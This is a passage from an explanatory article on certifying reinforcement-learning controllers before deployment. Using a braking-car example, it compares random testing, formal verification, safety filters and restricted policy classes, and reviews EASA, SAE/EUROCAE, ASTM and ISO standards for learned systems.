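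Training a policy to avoid unnecessary braking encourages it to drive the car close to the boundary, and a safety filter allows this. Errors near the boundary may therefore matter much more in use than in a test with uniformly distributed starts.

Test length is another limitation. A run of 100 steps can't reveal a violation at step 200, just as a threshold on the decay function can't rule out one far in the future. This is easy to fix for the braking car, because the engineer can run each test until the car stops.

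#### Scenario optimisation

Engineers often want to use the tests to adjust the learned region as well as to check it, and *scenario optimisation* gives a bound that still holds when they do. For example, they can run the policy from 3,000 fresh random starts and lower the threshold until the region excludes every start that failed. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new start is both inside the region and unsafe is again below 0.1%.

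This works because the engineers adjusted only one number. In a convex problem with ten adjustable numbers, they would need about 15,700 starts for the same guarantee. The method therefore suits a final adjustment better than training all the weights of a network, which is also not a convex problem.

#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* corrects the network's outputs instead. Suppose the engineers run the policy from 999 fresh starts and compare the network's value for each start with the worst constraint value that occurs in the run. If the largest underestimate is 0.12 m, they add 0.12 m to all the network's outputs. For a new start from the same distribution, the chance that the corrected value is still too low is at most 1 in 1,000.

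This needs fewer starts than the earlier test because its guarantee is weaker. The error rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of 999 starts the engineers might have drawn. For the set they drew, there can be a 37% chance that the true error rate is higher than 1 in 1,000.

With either method, engineers also have to check which starts the failure rate is calculated over. If only 1% of all starts lie in the learned region, a failure rate of 0.1% over all starts could mean that one in ten starts in the region is unsafe. Engineers can avoid this problem by fixing the region first and then drawing test starts only from inside it.

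### What would settle the dispute

Yang and colleagues concede that their training loop may never find a useful verified region, even where one exists, and that the difficulties of searching, shrinkage and computation persist as the dimension grows. The largest systems in their paper and in the follow-up by Clement and colleagues have six state variables. Many RL policies take far more inputs, such as the 72 sensor readings of the wheeled robot in the filtering experiments above. Testing may be the only practical option for these systems at present.

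Researchers who rely on learned regions concede that the exact theorems about feasibility functions don't cover the approximations they use in practice. Hao and colleagues, for example, limit their equivalence result to the exact violation measure.

Yang and colleagues and Clement and colleagues use both proof and sampling. They require a proof that the states in a region are safe, because a mistake there can cause a crash. They then estimate the verified region's coverage by sampling states and simulating 100 steps from each. Sampling is sensible here because an error in the estimate only misstates how useful the region is.

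Researchers could now compare random testing with verification directly on systems with up to six variables. They could train many networks, run a verifier on those that pass 3,000 fresh random tests, and measure how often a controller reaches the violations the verifier finds. If controllers almost never reach them, random testing would be more trustworthy than the 21 missed counterexamples suggest. If controllers often reach them, passing the tests would be a poor substitute for a proof, particularly for policies that operate close to the limit. Results on small systems might not carry over to policies with dozens of inputs, where the case for proof also depends on verifiers that can handle the trained policy itself.

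## What has to be certified before deployment

A proof that a learned region is valid doesn't settle the dispute over what the certificate should name. It should name whatever determines the action that reaches the brakes. None of the candidates suggested by the three views of feasibility (the optimisation problem, the largest safe set X\* and the trained policy) suits every system. If a network controls the car alone, the certificate should name the exact version of the network. If a filter can overrule the network, it should name the filter and its fallback policy. If the network can only choose from a fixed list of controllers, it should name the list.

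Even a correct certificate about X\* shows only that some policy could stop the car, not that the controller will. The quadcopter experiments of Yun and colleagues showed that a certificate for a network together with its filter does not cover the network alone.

### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim states the starting states, the real constraint, the version of the controller, the model with its disturbance bounds, and the evidence. For the braking car, it could read as follows:

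*Version 1 always brakes at 5 m/s². From any speed up to 10 m/s and any distance of at least 12 m, it keeps d at or above 0 forever, provided the brakes deliver at least 4.5 m/s². The evidence is a calculation in the stepped model, in which a car braking at 4.5 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in 11.6 m.*

Leaving out any part invites a false conclusion.

| Part left out | False conclusion | Why it is false |
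|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Version 1 is safe from 8 m at 10 m/s, because X\* begins at 5.5 m | It needs 10.5 m to stop |
| Real constraint | From 12 m, it always stays 2 m clear of the obstacle | It stops 1.5 m away |
| Controller version | Version 2, which brakes at 4 m/s², is also safe from 12 m | It needs 13 m |
| Model and bounds | Version 1 is safe from 12 m on ice, where the brakes deliver 1 m/s² | It needs 50.5 m |
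| Evidence | Every start is safe, because 3,000 random runs had no crash | The runs only show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1% |

Checking the starting states against X\* is valid only if the controller always keeps the state in X\*. The check is easy to misuse because engineers can compute X\* without the network and need not recompute it when the network changes.

#### Starting states and operating range

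Separate limits on each quantity rarely describe a feasible region exactly, though engineers often specify operating ranges this way. One such range might allow speeds up to 20 m/s and distances of at least 10.5 m. Version 1 needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s but 41 m from 20 m/s, so this range includes starts that end in a crash. Raising the minimum distance to 41 m would make the range safe but would also exclude a car 40 m away at 5 m/s, which needs only 2.75 m to stop.

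The car also leaves its starting range in normal use. If it starts 12 m away at 10 m/s, it is 11 m away after one step. The engineer therefore needs a second, larger set that contains every state the car can reach from the permitted starts. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the distance fell below 12 m would go off even in safe runs.

Tsai and colleagues checked whether every permitted starting state of their quadcopter lies in its certified region. The permitted errors in position and velocity form a six-dimensional box with 64 corners. Their Lyapunov function is convex, so its maximum over the box occurs at a corner. The largest of the 64 corner values was 0.11% of the value at the region's boundary, so every permitted starting state is well inside the region.

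However, they warn that meeting the bounds on tracking error does not guarantee that the system meets any other physical constraint. A quadcopter could follow its path almost perfectly and still hit a wall that the path runs through.

#### The version that runs on the vehicle

The version being certified includes the network's weights, the code that processes sensor readings, the numerical precision and the time the controller takes to respond. If full braking takes effect one step late, the car covers another metre at 10 m/s and needs 6.5 m to stop instead of 5.5 m. The claim should also account for sensor errors. If the distance reading is 0.3 m too high, a filter that intervenes at a measured 5.5 m actually intervenes at 5.2 m, where a crash is already certain.

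### When the road is wet

Suppose an engineer certifies full braking from 6.5 m at 10 m/s. On a dry road the car stops with 1 m to spare. A wet road cuts its braking to 7 m/s², so it loses only 0.7 m/s in each step and needs

0.1 × (10 + 9.3 + 8.6 + … + 0.2) = 7.65 m.

The certificate is now false. The car hits the obstacle during the tenth step, at 3.7 m/s, although the proof contained no mistake.

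The effect on other controllers depends on whether the wet road caps braking at 7 m/s² or makes every braking action 30% weaker. The table gives the distance each controller needs at 10 m/s.

| Controller | Dry road | Braking capped at 7 m/s² | All braking 30% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, always 5 m/s² | 10.5 m | 10.5 m | 14.8 m |
| Filter that can brake fully | 5.5 m | 7.65 m | 7.65 m |
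| Any policy that brakes at 5–10 m/s² | 10.5 m | 10.5 m | 14.8 m |

The certificate for version 1 remains true if the wet road only caps the maximum braking, because the policy never brakes harder than that cap, but the certificate fails if the wet road makes all braking weaker. "Braking may be up to 30% worse" could describe either case, so it is too vague for a certificate.

Both cases affect the filter, and the consequences are worse than the table shows. A filter designed for a dry road lets a coasting car get closer than 6.5 m before first braking. At 10 m/s the car needs 7.65 m to stop on the wet road, so if the policy always coasts, every approach at that speed ends in a crash. A certified filter makes policies more likely to use the whole safe set, which leaves no margin if the set is wrong.

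A proof can also fail while the car remains safe. Full braking keeps the car within the one-second rule, d ≥ v, at speeds up to 10 m/s on a dry road, but only up to 7 m/s on the wet road. The proof therefore fails for a car 10 m away at 10 m/s, although that car would stop with 2.35 m to spare. The rule's gap happens to be large enough despite the error, but the engineer needs a new proof before relying on it.

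### Robust and probabilistic regions

To allow for model error, we can let the next state depend on a disturbance w, such as grip or wind, as well as on the state and action. W is the set of values that w may take. This gives three new regions:

- The *robust feasible region* of a policy, X(π, W), contains the states from which π satisfies the real constraint forever, whatever sequence of disturbances from W occurs.
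- The *robust largest safe set*, X\*(W), contains the states from which at least one policy does so.
- The *probabilistic feasible region*, X(π, δ), contains the states from which π satisfies the real constraint forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The robust largest safe set has its own reachability equation,

F(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of (max over w of F(x′)) }.

The controller chooses its action before it knows the disturbance, so each action must be judged by its worst outcome. If full braking can produce a deceleration anywhere from 7 to 10 m/s², the worst outcome is 7 m/s² at every step, and the smallest distance in X\*(W) for a car at 10 m/s is 7.65 m.

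Allowing more disturbances can only shrink the region. If W also includes ice, the limit at 10 m/s rises to 50.5 m. An engineer may reasonably exclude ice from W and keep the car off icy roads, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect ice in time to stop.

#### Unknown conditions

A state can be safe under each condition separately and still lie outside the robust set. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its lane. In each step the wind pushes it 1 m to the left or right, and the controller can push it by up to 1 m in either direction. If the controller knows the wind's direction, it can cancel the push from every permitted position. If it doesn't know, every action lets at least one of the two winds push the vehicle out of bounds, so the robust set is empty. Certifying a separate controller for each condition is therefore not enough unless the system can tell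 which condition it is in.

#### Probabilities

Suppose the road is wet on 1% of approaches and dry on the rest. Full braking from 6.5 m at 10 m/s then fails with probability 0.01. The state belongs to X(π, δ) for δ = 0.01, but not to the robust region.

Oh and colleagues would reject this state, because they require every possible outcome to be safe, however unlikely. They still maximise the average reward, so probabilities affect how well the policy performs but not which states count as safe. They connect this requirement to the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which a system should never fail in a specified way. This spares engineers from estimating how often it rains, but they still have to decide which conditions are possible, which may be just as hard for some systems.

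Small risks also add up. If the chance of failure is one in a million per step and there are ten steps per second, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 3.5%. Over an endless run it is 100%. A probabilistic claim about a system that runs indefinitely therefore needs a time limit. The car doesn't need one, because each approach ends when the car stops.

The claim also has to state what the probability refers to. "Safe with probability 99%" could mean that every start fails on 1% of runs, or that 1% of starts fail every time. The failure count alone cannot distinguish these cases if each run uses a new start and a new road.

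### Certifying the frozen policy

The most direct way to certify a network is to freeze it and prove that its own feasible region contains the operating range, usually by finding a forward-invariant set. This adds no filter, so it needs no extra computation on the vehicle and the network performs as it did in training. But if the network brakes late, the certified region may be small.

A retrained policy needs new evidence, although part of the old proof may still apply. Yang and colleagues verify that every state in the region is acceptable and that the policy never takes the system out of it. The first property does not depend on the policy, so only the second has to be checked again.

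For the one-second rule on a dry road, the second check is a single inequality. In the next state, the rule requires d − 0.1v ≥ v − 0.1b, where b is the braking in m/s². The policy must therefore brake at

b ≥ 11v − 10d.

At 10 m/s, the inequality requires full braking at 10 m, 5 m/s² at 10.5 m, and no braking at 11 m. Any new version that satisfies it throughout the region, at speeds up to 10 m/s, is covered by the same certificate. For a neural network, however, the engineer has to prove that the inequality holds at infinitely many states.

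If the evidence comes from random tests, testing more retrained versions raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. A version whose true failure rate is 0.1% passes 3,000 clean runs about 5% of the time. If an engineer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%, each version needs about 6,000 clean runs. Engineers who keep training until a version passes, without recording how many failed, can't make this correction.

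This route currently scales poorly, since the largest systems with verified regions in the previous section had six state variables. It also provides no protection if the car starts outside the certified range or the model is wrong.

### Certifying a filter around any policy

With a filter, engineers must prove that the safe set is control-invariant, that the filter always finds an action that keeps the system in it, and that both hold under the real system's disturbances. The task policy needs no proof, so engineers can retrain or replace it without affecting the safety certificate.

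The filter of Yun and colleagues needs a separate proof of invariance only for the small set that the backup policy must reach. The backup policy is still part of the certified version of the system, because retraining it changes which states are protected. Giving the backup policy more time never shrinks the protected set, but it adds constraints that the filter must satisfy at each step.

The guarantee also depends on the implementation. The theory requires the backup trajectory to satisfy its constraints at every moment, but the program checks only a finite number of moments. Yun and colleagues rely on smooth dynamics and a sufficiently fast control rate to keep the constraints satisfied between checks. They also assume that the dynamics are known and free of random disturbances, an assumption that could fail on a wet road.

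#### The effect on performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. Yun and colleagues have a weaker result for their filter. Their ideal trained policy is the best one the backup policy can certify, and it matches the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy can certify that policy too.

Retraining or changing the filter can also affect performance without affecting safety. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which policies that had not learned to account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, the filter kept overriding them, and the system oscillated. They therefore recommend training and deploying a policy with the same filter. If an engineer replaces a dry-road filter with a wet-road one, the old policy remains safe but may need retraining to perform well.

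Filters can also speed up training. On the circling task, training converged in substantially fewer steps with the rollout-based filter than with the other methods, probably because the filter kept the robot from spending time on unsafe manoeuvres. The difference was smaller on the navigation task, where the direct path to the goal was often safe.

The filter approach can fail because a learned filter accepts unsafe states or because a correct filter receives a bad distance reading. Retraining the policy fixes neither error, since every policy depends on the same filter.

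### Certifying a class of policies

The third route is to restrict the choices available to any policy and prove that every permitted sequence of choices is safe. The certificate for Tsai and colleagues' quadcopter library therefore remains valid however much the policy is retrained.

The certificate applies only to the library it was proved for. The certified library uses scaling factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 for the settings that govern how fast its controllers correct position errors. Tsai and colleagues found no shared Lyapunov function for the library that used factors of 0.6, 1 and 1.6. An engineer who adds a more aggressive controller would therefore have to repeat the proof for the whole library.

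This restriction reduces performance, but the experiments don't show by how much. In calm air, the policy with the certified library outperformed the fixed controller and hovered more accurately than the policy with the wider library. In a 2 m/s wind, it hovered more accurately than both but reached the target on time in only 82% of runs, while the other two always did, so it traded punctuality for precision. All three remained physically safe.

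In tests outside the proof's assumptions, with errors in the vehicle's mass, inertia and motor strength, every run was safe, but the policy met the deadline in only 22.5% of them. A safety certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will complete its task. The approach also fails when the real system differs enough from the model, as it did with the 100 ms delay.

#### What a change invalidates

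The routes differ most in how much work a change creates.

| Change | Frozen policy | Filter | Policy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights in the task network | Check again | Certificate stands | Certificate stands |
| New fallback policy | Not applicable | Check again | Not applicable |
| New controller in the library | Not applicable | Not applicable | Check again |
| Road or brakes outside the stated bounds | Check again | Check again | Check again |
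| Stricter real constraint | Check again | Check again | Check again |

A filter is usually the better choice for a policy that engineers expect to retrain often, because it restricts the policy less than a fixed list of actions does. A policy class makes sense when a suitable library already exists and the vehicle has little spare computing power. Freezing the policy suits a small system that will rarely change.

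### What aviation and road-vehicle standards ask

Aviation regulators have started writing rules for learned systems but have not finished the parts that apply to reinforcement learning (RL). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026, and responses to them were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

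The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the framework will extend to RL later. EASA (2026) has begun to address RL in separate technical guidance, a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. The guidance also covers "advanced automation" in which the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on it ended on 12 August.

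#### Operating domain

EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, along with robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). These requests match several parts of the claim above.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, which leaves much of the method to the developer. The paper proposes starting from a description of how the whole system will operate and deriving the learned component's operational design domain from it. For a controller, this derivation should also take the feasible region into account. Otherwise, a domain with sensible ranges for speed and distance could still include states from which the controller crashes.

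#### Frozen models

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing guidelines for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft whose first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt after training. It also excludes the most safety-critical functions, those at levels A and B on a scale from A (most demanding) to E.

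Freezing an RL policy would therefore not bring it within the first issue, because the policy did not come from supervised learning. A network that imitates solutions from model predictive control might qualify, since engineers train it offline on examples with known answers. The two networks could have identical weights and drive the car identically, yet only one would be in scope. That distinction makes sense for guidelines that assess the development process, but a claim about X(π) depends only on what the policy does.

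The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which fits a certificate that names an exact version. SAE International and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. They plan to cover RL in a second issue, and an analysis of what RL would require is due by 30 June 2027.

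#### Run-time monitors

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, is closest to the filter route. It covers using run-time assurance to keep a complex function within safe bounds. This could avoid some of the difficulty of certifying a network, because SAE International and EUROCAE leave conventional software to existing standards. Those standards could presumably apply to a filter that uses a formula or a precomputed table, since it has no learned part. A filter with a neural feasibility function would raise the same certification questions as the policy it supervises.

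ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI systems in road vehicles. A learned braking controller would still need a claim specific to its own road conditions and stopping distances, because a general standard can't provide them.

### Use outside simulation

Most of the evidence for the three routes comes from simulation, including the tests by Oh, Tsai and Yun and their colleagues. Oh and colleagues cite work that applied learned reachability filters to walking robots, manipulation, air traffic control and car racing, but applying a filter is a weaker result than certifying one.

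The filter that He and colleagues used on a real robot relied on a learned value function to judge when the robot was in danger. The hardware runs showed that the method could work outside a simulator, but they did not establish a region in which the robot was always safe. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in a similar network for the simulated robot dog. This doesn't mean the real robot was unsafe, but it shows why a learned filter itself needs to be checked, even after successful runs.

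*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a more cautious arrangement, a trial in which an RL agent trained to manage aircraft would make recommendations with its policy frozen and a human controller would decide on each one. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air traffic service NATS, built a simulation of the London control centre's airspace from data on more than 20 million flights.

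Because the policy is frozen, evidence from before the trial still applies to the version in use. The human controller acts as the filter, but this does not prove safety. Two aircraft can be well separated but already on course for a conflict that is hard to avoid, like the car that is still 5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The controller's approval therefore protects the aircraft only if the controller can recognise such a situation in time to act.
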